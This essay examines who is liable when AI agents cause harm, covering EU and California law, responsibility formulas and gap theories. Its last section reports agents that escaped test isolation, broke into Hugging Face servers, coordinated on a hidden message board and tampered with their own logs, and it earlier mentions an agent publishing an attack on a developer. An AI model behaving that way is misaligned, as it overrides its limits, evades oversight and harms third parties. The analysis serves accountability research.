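4. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
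5. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
6. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The sixth step should help most in countries such as Germany, where a claimant normally has to convince the judge of much more than a bare probability.

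The fourth step would have changed the dispute over Tesla's data. Under these rules, a court could have presumed that Autopilot was defective because Tesla failed to hand over the snapshot, even if the failure was an honest mistake. The presumption might have lapsed once everyone had the data, but the plaintiffs could have relied on it if the police had thrown the car's computers away.

Manufacturers can generally avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under their control, though member states may remove this defence. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, it is liable for defects in the software.

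The list of damage in the second step excludes several cases described so far. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as Moffatt's, or discrimination. PocketOS could not claim for its deleted database because it is a company and the data was for professional use. A leak of personal data is also not enough on its own, so Martin Hale would need to rely on European data-protection law. Under that law, a company that processed data unlawfully must show that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

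A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of the excluded claims. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it formally did so that October. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on each country's law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new European law.

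### California's section 1714.46

California has taken a narrower approach. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. In California, an airline would therefore lose the argument that its chatbot is a separate entity.

The section leaves other defences available, including that the defendant's system did not cause the harm, that the defendant could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was wholly or partly at fault. The claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other basis for liability. The section contains no presumption for cases where records are missing.

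A developer cannot argue to a California jury that its agent acted on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen what the agent did. The same evidence may support both arguments, so the foreseeability defence may let developers make part of the barred argument in another form. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two.

### One burst pipe under both regimes

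Suppose an energy company sells an agent that controls its customers' home heating. The company built the agent on another firm's language model. On a freezing night, the agent turns off the heating in Nadia Berg's house, and a burst pipe does 30,000 euros of damage. Her phone shows that the agent did this at 1:10 a.m., but not why. She had told the agent that she would be away the following week. Perhaps the model misread her message, or perhaps the energy company's software gave the model the wrong date. The energy company lost its logs when it changed cloud providers, and the model's developer had already deleted its own.

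If Berg lives in the EU and the agent came onto the market after 9 December 2026, she has a good claim. The agent is a product, the energy company is its manufacturer, and damage to a home is covered. She can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, but the company will answer that it no longer has the logs. It's unclear whether that triggers the presumption that applies when a defendant fails to disclose evidence, since the duty to disclose covers only evidence the defendant holds.

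She probably doesn't need that presumption. A court could well regard turning off the heating on a freezing night as an obvious malfunction, and a burst pipe is typical of the damage this would cause. If the court disagrees, she can argue that the lost logs and the system's complexity make proof excessively difficult and that a defect is likely. Either way, she can win against the energy company without finding out which explanation is right, because the company is liable for the whole product.

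Her claim against the model's developer is weaker. She would have to show that the model was probably defective, and both explanations fit the facts. The developer could also try to prove that the fault lay in how the energy company had designed the agent. If the court holds both companies liable, Berg can collect the full sum from either, and neither can exclude its liability to her in its terms of service. If only the energy company pays, it will have to recover the money from the developer without any logs. The energy company, which could have kept the evidence, would therefore bear most of the cost of losing it.

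Now suppose the house is in the California mountains and the damage is $30,000. Section 1714.46 stops both companies from arguing that the agent acted on its own. But it lets the energy company blame the model and the developer blame the energy company's software, and Berg has no logs to answer either argument.

She has other options. In a California design-defect case, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. To use this rule, Berg would have to persuade the court that the agent is a product, which American courts have not settled for software, and that its design caused the damage. She could also ask the court to infer carelessness from the event itself, as in Ybarra's case. If the logs were lost by accident, their loss would help her much less, as the plaintiffs found when they sought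 severe sanctions against Tesla.

If Berg can prove that both companies were at fault, California law lets her collect the whole repair bill from either one. In the Tesla case, by contrast, Florida law limited Tesla's compensatory damages to its share of the fault. Berg's main difficulty in California is therefore proving that at least one of the companies was at fault.

### Can existing law cope?

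Herbosch, who teaches AI law at KU Leuven, thinks critics exaggerate how different AI is from other products. Developers choose the training data, the design and the safeguards, so they can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and they can spread the cost through their prices. Users should answer for the risks they understand. If a doctor knows a tool's error rate and relies on it without using medical judgement, it makes little sense to blame only the developer. Holding developers liable for everything could also discourage them from releasing useful but imperfect tools.

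His defence of existing law is qualified. He wants courts to treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable for it, and he wants stronger liability for developers whose systems are too complex for users to understand. He acknowledges that without something like a presumption of causation, victims bear the burden of proof, which gives companies less reason to prevent harm. He also accepts that more capable AI may eventually require deeper legal reform.

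Rossini (2026), however, maintains in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps remain, especially for the developers of AI models. The Berg case illustrates why developers are hard to hold liable. The injured person has no contract with the developer, another company has built a system around the model, and the records needed to tell the developer's mistakes from that company's may not exist. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes a market in which model providers commonly supply the companies that sell agents.

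Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) adds the cloud provider and the user to the parties who might share responsibility. Dividing that responsibility is even harder when a model's weights are released, because a business may adapt the model and run it on a third company's servers.

Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, focuses mainly on agents that pass work to other companies' agents. She thinks three established doctrines are hard to apply to them. The law on component parts assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts, but one agent may choose another in the middle of a task. An employer's liability depends on someone having authorised the work, but no person chose this combination of agents. When several wrongdoers share liability, a court needs to know what each contributed, which is nearly impossible without a record of what passed between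 the agents.

She recommends compulsory logging at each handover, verifiable identities that link each agent to its developer, and rules for dividing liability. One such rule would presume that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. She also criticises section 1714.46 for not specifying which of several companies it bars from blaming the AI. That criticism seems mistaken, because the section covers every defendant that developed, modified or used the system. The larger problem is that each company can still blame the others.

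Herbosch and Srinivasan disagree less than they appear to. Herbosch mostly has in mind cases where the claimant can identify the developer and the user, and existing law works reasonably well there, as it did for Moffatt and the Benavides family. Srinivasan describes cases in which nobody can say whose agent failed. In those cases, Herbosch's proposal on lost chances would still require evidence of how likely each company was to have caused the harm. A rule that presumes a defect when evidence is missing would help these claimants more than a new theory of what an AI agent is.

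The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises several other changes that legal scholars have proposed. Christina Lee calls developers "shadow principals" because they continue to influence an agent after someone else starts using it, for example by making a shopping agent favour certain stores. Agency law has no category for them, and she wants to adapt its duties of loyalty to cover them. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl would rely mainly on computer science techniques, including agents that explain their plans before acting. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily making them legal persons. Those duties might prevent harm, but an injured person would still need someone who could pay compensation.

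The dispute matters in practice in the United States, where the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main federal hacking law, for example, requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acts on its own.

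Two proposals in Congress would change this. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they did not reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Claimants would then no longer need records of how careful the developer had been, but they would presumably still have to link the harm to that developer's model.

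Ramakrishnan (2026), in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that lawsuits alone are not enough to govern the most advanced AI, calling liability after the event "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse." Society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks, so Ramakrishnan calls for government bodies or independent experts to check their work in advance. The case for such checks is strongest for harms so large that no company could pay for them.

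### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, have proposed sorting AI systems the way medieval English law sorted animals. Their scheme, described in Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026), sorts systems by how much risk they pose and whether someone can be held accountable for them.

| | Someone is accountable | No one is clearly accountable |
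|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pet dog: New York City's chatbot, which gave businesses wrong legal advice | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| Higher risk | Dangerous dog: a system that helps prioritise emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents without human oversight |

The owner of a pet dog must correct its mistakes and compensate anyone it harms. Dangerous dogs need closer regulation, but their owners remain liable. Medieval law mostly tolerated foxes. For the AI equivalent of foxes, the group would still hold a developer liable for deliberately releasing a malicious model or acting with extreme carelessness. People in medieval England killed wolves because nobody could control them. Farrar compares the wolves to the OpenAI agents that broke into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026, although those agents had an identifiable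 developer.

The scheme is useful because it separates accountability from danger. A hospital's system may be far more dangerous than a chatbot, yet an injured patient knows whom to sue. But the right-hand column mixes systems that have no owner with systems whose owner nobody can find. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh seemed to have no owner, like a fox, for six days. Its operator then came forward but stayed anonymous, so Shambaugh still had nobody to sue. Many places require owners to register their dogs because a dog without a collar may still have an owner.

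## How is responsibility divided, and can it fall on nobody?

The jury in the Tesla case put 33% of the fault on the company. Jurors reach such figures by judgement, but the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern proposed a way to calculate them in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They wanted to explain why a voter on the winning side seems less responsible for a result of 11–0 than for one of 6–5, even though every winning vote was a cause in both elections.

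Their formula measures how close each person came to deciding the outcome alone. Let *k* be the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for that person's choice to decide it. The person's degree of responsibility is then

1 / (*k* + 1)

If the vote was 6–5, any one of the winning voters could have changed the result, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If it was 11–0, five others would have had to switch first, so each has a degree of 1/6. Someone who did not cause the outcome has a degree of 0.

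Suppose the travel company has five people review each attachment before its agent sends it, and all five approve the wrong Martin Hale's itinerary. If the software needs just one approval, a reviewer's refusal would have stopped the email only if the other four had also refused. Each reviewer's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/5, or 1/*n* with *n* reviewers. If the software needs all five approvals, any single refusal would have stopped the email, so each reviewer's degree of responsibility is 1, however many reviewers there are.

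Adding reviewers who can each release an action alone dilutes responsibility. It also makes mistakes more likely to get through, because only one reviewer has to miss them. When every reviewer must approve, a mistake gets through only if all of them miss it, and each remains fully responsible.

The same arithmetic applies to failing to stop an agent. If any of five engineers can halt it and none does, each has a responsibility of 1. If two engineers must press the button together and neither does, each has a responsibility of 1/2, because neither could have stopped the agent alone.

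Some theorists use a stricter test, under which people are responsible only if they could have prevented the outcome themselves. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes a decision procedure as having a responsibility gap when nobody involved passes a test of this kind. The rule that needs only one approval would have such a gap, even though five people approved the email. Avoiding gaps can have drawbacks, though. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a result by Braham and van Hees about groups that judge options by several criteria, such as a panel choosing between job candidates. If the group's procedure leaves no gap and does not fragment responsibility among members, one member must be making the decision alone.

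### What the formula leaves out

The result depends on how the analyst describes the case. Suppose there are two reviewers and the software sends the email as soon as the first one approves. The second approval then causes nothing and gets a responsibility of 0. The first gets 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the analyst is allowed to consider a case in which the second reviewer approves but the software still doesn't send the email.

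The formula also leaves out the size of each contribution. Chockler and Halpern imagine a porch that can hold 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it, another dumps 100, and it collapses. Many people would hold the first person more responsible. But the porch would have held either load alone, so the formula gives each person a responsibility of 1 (the paper says 1/2, apparently by mistake). Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting contributions by size, but their weighted formula also gives both people 1 here.

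They acknowledge that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, since the formula ignores what people intended and what else they could have done. The formula does match some everyday judgements. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people assigned responsibility to members of a group after a triangle-counting game. The formula predicted their answers better than a model based only on whether a member's choice changed the outcome, and better than one based on how far off the member's count was. How normal or typical an event is also affects whether people call it a cause, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a definition of causation that takes this into account.

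### What each person knew

A reviewer may have cast the deciding approval without any way of knowing that the attachment was wrong. Chockler and Halpern therefore measure blame separately. A person's degree of blame is their average degree of responsibility across all the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was:

blame = Σ P(*s*) × responsibility in *s*

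"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" gives the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. None of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose an attachment needs only one approval from three reviewers. One of them thinks there is a 5% chance that it belongs to the wrong customer, expects the other two to approve it, and approves it without opening it. The reviewer's degree of blame for the leak is

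0.05 × 1/3 ≈ 0.02

If the reviewer's job included opening the attachment, and that would have raised the 5% to 90%, a critic could use 90%, which gives 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. If all three had to approve, the result would be 0.05 using 5% and 0.9 using 90%.

The choice between these figures matters more than the formula. If blame depended only on what people actually knew, a company could reduce its blame by keeping its reviewers ignorant. Chockler and Halpern point out that a lawyer can argue about what a doctor should have known about a drug's side effects, and they leave the court to decide which state of knowledge counts.

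Their method can also help set damages when the cause is uncertain. In one of their examples, a farmer's insecticide raises the chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a neighbour catches a cold that costs $300. The spraying accounts for a third of such colds, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3 and the damage attributable to the spraying is $100. Herbosch's suggestion of damages for a lost chance uses much the same reasoning.

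### Responsibility is not a pie

The degrees need not add up to 1. When all five reviewers must approve, their degrees add up to 5, and the voters' degrees in the 11–0 election add up to 11/6. Several philosophers think that responsibility should work this way. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) says that responsibility is "not a pie", because finding a second responsible person doesn't make the first person less responsible. Uber's decision to remove the second operator from its test cars, for instance, did not make it less important for the remaining operator to watch the road.

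Shares of compensation, however, do have to add up to the total awarded. If a leak costs $30,000, a court that awards full compensation must decide who pays it, and what each party pays need not match its degree of responsibility. Under joint and several liability, a claimant can collect the full sum from any one wrongdoer, even one who was only partly responsible. Some compensation schemes pay without deciding who was responsible. According to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), about 60% of a vaccine-injury fund's awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury.

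Other recent work on AI agents treats responsibility as a fixed quantity. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the shares of responsibility for each harm total 1. A party's contribution is the probability of the harm minus the probability it would have had without that party's decisions. The party's share is proportional to this contribution, provided that a reasonably informed party in its position would have foreseen the harm. Judging foresight by what a reasonably informed party would have known prevents companies from escaping responsibility by keeping poor records. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions such as those that set standards or certify products.

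This measure has a problem that Chockler and Halpern's formula avoids. Suppose the product's seller and the model's developer each introduce a fault that would have caused the Hale leak on its own. Removing either fault alone would not have prevented the leak, so both companies' contributions are zero and the institutions would bear all the responsibility. Chockler and Halpern's formula would give each company 1/2. Hu and colleagues also say that institutions bear the remainder only if they had the authority and capacity to close the gap and failed to. If they had neither, nobody bears the remainder.

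Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, use the same assumption to prove that accountability must sometimes fail in loops where people and AI agents respond to one another's actions. Their proof rests on three requirements: only parties who helped cause an outcome may bear responsibility for it, nobody's share may exceed the probability with which they could have foreseen it, and the shares must total 1.

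They measure an agent's autonomy, Λ, from 0 to 1, by combining how much it acts outside what people would approve with how independent its beliefs are of theirs. In their model, there are outcomes that nobody in the loop can foresee with a probability above 1 − Λ, where Λ is that of the least autonomous agent in the loop. The shares of *m* members can therefore total at most *m*(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever

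Λ > 1 − 1/*m*

With one manager and two agents, the threshold is 2/3. If Λ is 0.8, each of the three can bear at most 0.2 of the responsibility, so 0.4 cannot be assigned to any of them. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that no additional oversight or auditing can fix this unless the agents become less autonomous.

The mathematics may be right, but the requirements are doubtful. Anyone who denies that responsibility is a fixed amount to be divided will reject the requirement that the shares add up to 1, and without it the contradiction disappears in this example. The requirement that a person's share cannot exceed the probability with which they foresaw the outcome is even stranger. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger, who dies. He foresaw the death with a probability of 1/6, so he could bear at most 1/6 of the responsibility,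 even though nobody else was involved. If the requirements fail for a killing that involves no AI, their failure for autonomous agents is weak evidence that AI poses a special problem.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises his reasoning, which concerns machines that learn. It runs roughly as follows:

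1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns can change its behaviour after leaving its manufacturer, so in some cases neither the manufacturer nor the operator has that control or can make that prediction.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for what the machine does in those cases.

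Matthias thought that society would have to choose between giving up such machines and accepting the gap.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007, but added the moral premise that nations may fight a war justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes. He argued that the programmers are not responsible for choices the weapon makes by itself, especially if they warned the military that it might attack the wrong target. The commanding officer is not responsible either, because the officer's orders don't determine whom the weapon attacks. The weapon is not responsible because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

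Both arguments depend on how precisely people need to predict what a machine will do. Uber's engineers could not have predicted that their software would misjudge Elaine Herzberg's path on a particular night in March, but the company knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks and trained its operators for this. If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough, Matthias's second premise is false in many real cases, including this one. The premise is more plausible when a system causes a kind of harm that nobody had reason to consider.

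*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* discusses a company that deploys a chatbot as a health service. A user asks the chatbot a neutral question and gets dangerous medical misinformation. Nobody can trace the answer to one setting or decision, but the paper holds that if the harm was plainly foreseeable, the company still caused it in the relevant sense. The user's problem is a lack of evidence, most of which the company holds. Disclosure orders and presumptions like those in the EU's Product Liability Directive address that problem without a new theory of responsibility.

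### Four gaps and one test

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think the debate has concentrated too narrowly on blame. They distinguish four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | An agent leaks data in a way that even a careful company would not have foreseen |
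| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to the people it affects | A doctor can't explain to a patient why a program missed a tumour |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | Houston's school district couldn't explain its teachers' scores |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able to perform it | The travel company and the product's seller each assume that the other reads the alerts |

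A remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. A strict liability law would compensate the victim of the unforeseeable leak, but it would not make anyone blameworthy. If Houston had published its algorithm, teachers could have understood their scores, but publication would not have shown whose job it was to correct mistakes.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions under which people remain in control of a system and responsible for it. A deployer can check both before anything goes wrong. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the moral reasons that matter in the situation. The second, tracing, is that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for what it does.

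PocketOS would probably have failed the tracing test before its agent deleted anything. Crane did not know the token could delete data, and it seems nobody else at the company knew the agent could reach such a powerful credential. If someone had asked who understood everything the agent could do and found nobody, that would have been a good reason to wait.

However, a company could satisfy this condition by naming a junior employee who understands the system perfectly but has no power to stop it, which would create a moral crumple zone. The test therefore works best together with the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority. One person may also understand only part of the danger. At Uber, engineers had not designed the software to account for jaywalkers, and managers knew that some operators used their phones. The danger came from the combination, so a useful trace would have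 to lead to someone who understood both.

### Those who deny the gap

*Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts philosophers into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept that they exist but aren't very concerned, and those who are concerned. Daniel Tigard belongs to the first group. He thinks people hold one another responsible in several ways, only some of which involve blame, so someone can usually be asked to explain or correct what happened. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe his alternative as corrective responsibility, which is forward-looking.

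*Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022) challenges pessimists about responsibility gaps to specify when a gap occurs and to explain why it would be bad. The second challenge is harder to answer than it looks, because people already manage some harms that are nobody's fault, such as earthquake damage, with insurance and building codes. If an AI system causes harm even though everyone involved took proper care, it may be true that nobody deserves blame.

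John Danaher has described a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm but no one is a suitable target. They may then blame the nearest employee because that is convenient. This is a good reason to worry about how people react to such a gap, but it does not show that anyone was responsible.

### Too many responsible parties

Baum and colleagues go further than Tigard or Königs and argue that AI agents are more likely to produce too many responsible parties than too few. Their main example is an agent that manages a research leader's email, handling dozens of messages an hour and declining meetings on her behalf. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week most of them go to students who need supervision. She never approved that pattern and could not have noticed it in any single message.

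Under a theory that requires control over each act, nobody would be responsible. Baum and colleagues start instead from the supervisor's role, which obliges her to guard against neglecting students. Before the agent started, she could have specified its purposes and limits, the values it should weigh and the cases it should refer to her. She could also have revised these after reviewing its work. Because she could have taken these precautions, she owes the students an answer.

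Someone who must answer for an agent's refusals may not deserve blame for them. She might justify the refusals by showing that the agent ranked the requests correctly, or admit that her instructions were inadequate but offer an excuse, such as a gap she could not reasonably have known about. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. Baum and colleagues call this duty to answer strict moral answerability, because she has it even if she did nothing wrong.

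The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people can answer only for harms they had an opportunity to avoid, and that they have no such opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable. Kiener, who co-wrote the paper, replies that the opportunity can come earlier. Someone who could have taken precautions against a type of harm had a chance to respond to the reasons against it, even if the particular instance was a surprise.

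If the leader's instructions were good but the software failed to follow them, the software's provider must answer for that failure. The leader and the provider may both be answerable for a single harm, and on this account each must answer for it in full. The practical problem is then deciding whom to ask first, which is easier to solve than having nobody to ask.

The account is persuasive for one person with one agent, but less complete than the word "abundance" suggests. Baum and colleagues leave out deployments in which several people share oversight or several agents negotiate with one another, where it is hardest to find out who did what. They also leave open who must pay. They acknowledge that an answer can become a formality if a company produces documents and reviews that don't affect what its agents do.

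Baum and colleagues disagree with Matthias less than their conclusions imply. He was concerned with cases in which nobody had enough control to be responsible for what the machine did, while they claim to close only the gap in accountability. When an agent causes a harm that nobody could have foreseen, somebody can owe the victim an explanation even if nobody deserves blame.

### Can a set-up make accountability impossible?

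In their 20-question study, Nguyen and colleagues take the more pessimistic view that some combinations of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible.

To identify the conditions responsible, they searched one database for papers on AI or algorithms that used words beginning with "unaccountab". The search returned 472 results. They added papers found through citations, then selected their 15 from the combined set. The 27 interviews came from a broader project and were with 13 technical specialists, seven legal specialists and seven who worked on the social side of AI. One researcher coded all the interviews, and the team settled disagreements by discussion without measuring how often coders would agree. The search term also favoured papers about failures. The list is therefore a reasonable guide to what can go wrong, but not to how often it does.

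Each question corresponds to one condition on the list. The team answered the questions for OpenClaw using its documentation, a security analysis and Shambaugh's account of the attack on him. In the table below, "no" means the condition is present. The last column lists what the team thinks could remove the condition.

| Question | Answer for OpenClaw | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Is a particular person in the organisation accountable for bad outcomes? | No. It has hundreds of contributors and no designated owner | Existing measures |
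| If several organisations are involved, is it clear which one is accountable? | No. The licence disclaims liability throughout the supply chain | New rules or incentives |
| Does accountability survive when agents, models or data form chains? | No. An agent can rewrite its own personality file | New rules or incentives |
| Do the rules apply equally to powerful organisations? | No. OpenAI supplies core capabilities but does not answer for their use | New rules or incentives |
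| Is the actor a legal person? | No | None |
| Does the AI have the human characteristics that accountability needs? | No. It is software | None |
| Has anyone questioned the assumption that AI cannot face sanctions? | No. The documentation does not discuss it | New rules or incentives |
| Do laws specify what accountability requires? | No. Experts dispute how the EU's AI Act applies | New rules or incentives, but none where no law exists |
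| Do builders and operators engage with the relevant standards? | No. More than 26% of community plugins have vulnerabilities | New rules or incentives |
| Can anyone explain a particular output? | No. The model is a black box | Existing measures |
| Can anyone trace an outcome to a decision, data source or person? | No. Operators do not have to register agents | New rules or incentives |
| Can the AI understand consequences and learn from them? | No. The agent apologised, then carried on elsewhere | None |
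| Can human oversight keep up? | No. The agent published its attack before anyone could intervene | New rules or incentives |
| Will the arrangements still work as the system changes? | No. Personality files, memories and plugins all change | New rules or incentives |
| Does accountability stay with the responsible party? | No. The licence and default settings shift it elsewhere | Either, depending on the case |
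| Do people use their own judgement? | Problem not detected | Either, depending on the case |
| Can people tell the AI from a human? | No. The agent had a human-seeming identity | Either, depending on the case |
| Can the person formally responsible intervene? | No. There is no central off switch | Existing measures |
| Do the people involved avoid claiming that the system is too complex to govern? | Problem not detected | New rules or incentives |
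| Does accountability survive pressure to make money? | Problem not detected | New rules or incentives |

Nguyen and colleagues think three of the 17 conditions they found have no possible remedy. All three concern things the AI itself lacks: legal personhood, human characteristics and moral understanding. A spam filter lacks them too, so these conditions aren't specific to OpenClaw. They also don't prevent accountability, because a person or company can answer for the system.

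Nguyen and colleagues accept that governance can assign liability to people regardless of fault, but they say this relocates accountability rather than restoring it. That distinction matters much less to someone like Scott Shambaugh, who wants a person to explain what happened and put it right, than to a philosopher who wants to know whether a machine can be accountable.

For most of the other conditions, the claim depends on what counts as effort. Nguyen and colleagues define their thesis so that no effort can achieve accountability while the set-up stays the same, which makes it close to true by definition. They concede that people can change the set-up. If changing the rules, the licence or the way someone runs an agent counts as effort, then "regardless of effort" is wrong for 16 of the 20 conditions by their own classification. Even the partial exception, a place where no law exists,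 would end if a legislature passed one.

The OpenClaw results fit this reading, because several of the answers describe how one anonymous person ran one agent. A company could run the same software with a named owner, complete logs, an account labelled as a bot and a rule that a person must approve public posts. The answers about ownership, tracing, oversight and human-seeming identities might all change. The answer about intervention seems too pessimistic even for this case, because Rathbun's operator could have shut the agent down at any time, even without a central off switch.

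The paper's more useful point is that some organisations benefit when nobody has to answer for what an AI system did. It cites Vesa and Tienari, who use the term "rationalized unaccountability" for cases where organisations present AI as objective and independent of human influence, which protects them from consequences. Investigators should then ask who chose the arrangement and who could have changed it, because those people controlled whether anyone would have to answer for an output, even if they had no control over the output itself.

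A hidden operator also limits which forums can act. A court needs a defendant, so in the Rathbun case the main forum was the open-source community, which could only discuss and judge. The agent could also persuade members of that community. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mainly in discussions that linked directly to its blog.

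## How did the chain hold when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. They got past this isolation and, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. These agents belonged to a large company that kept transcripts of their work, so the five questions ought to be much easier to answer than for the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, which had an anonymous operator and left few public records.

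### Identifying the agents

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

The companies had made the connection the day before by comparing records. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to an attack on its systems. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Nobody had designed these records to match, and if the agents had left fewer traces, Hugging Face might have waited much longer to learn whose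 agents had attacked it.

OpenAI took another week to describe the models accurately. On 21 July it named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". It later explained that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and its technical report attributes most of the intrusion to that prototype. On 29 July OpenAI was still finding and shutting down a leftover version from the same family.

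METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI, examined what the agents did and identified 1,200 that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). About 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI ran all of them, so a court can identify a defendant without working out which agent did what.

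The reviewers also found that the agents had tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions. An investigator would therefore need records that the agents could not reach, as well as records that the company could not secretly edit.

### What OpenAI had switched off

OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer, so it set every constraint. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the tests ran with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The models refused hacking requests less often, and OpenAI had left out the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking. It wanted to measure the most the models could do, which a test with the safeguards on would have underestimated.

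That is a legitimate reason, and OpenAI relied on isolation to make up for the reduced safeguards. But agents had already got around the isolation in May and June, and in early July they disabled an internal service that many tests shared. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the open internet again on 8 July. The public accounts explain why OpenAI reduced the safeguards, but they do not identify who approved the reduction or the restart.

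They also don't include the agents' instructions. Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt, so outsiders cannot tell whether it prohibited attacks on other companies. Some agents generated text that treated the attack as off limits. One described using a leaked credential against Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", then mentioned its goal of finding a solution. Whatever the prompt contained, nothing outside the model enforced a ban on attacking other companies.

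The choice of tasks also mattered. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had let some agents work on them for far longer than its customers' agents can. It now counts the agents' lack of a safe way to give up among the causes.

### Four warnings

OpenAI's staff or monitoring tools noticed something wrong on at least four occasions, three of them before the attack:

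| Date | What they noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to stop |
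| 5 July | Staff restoring the disabled service found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests two days later |
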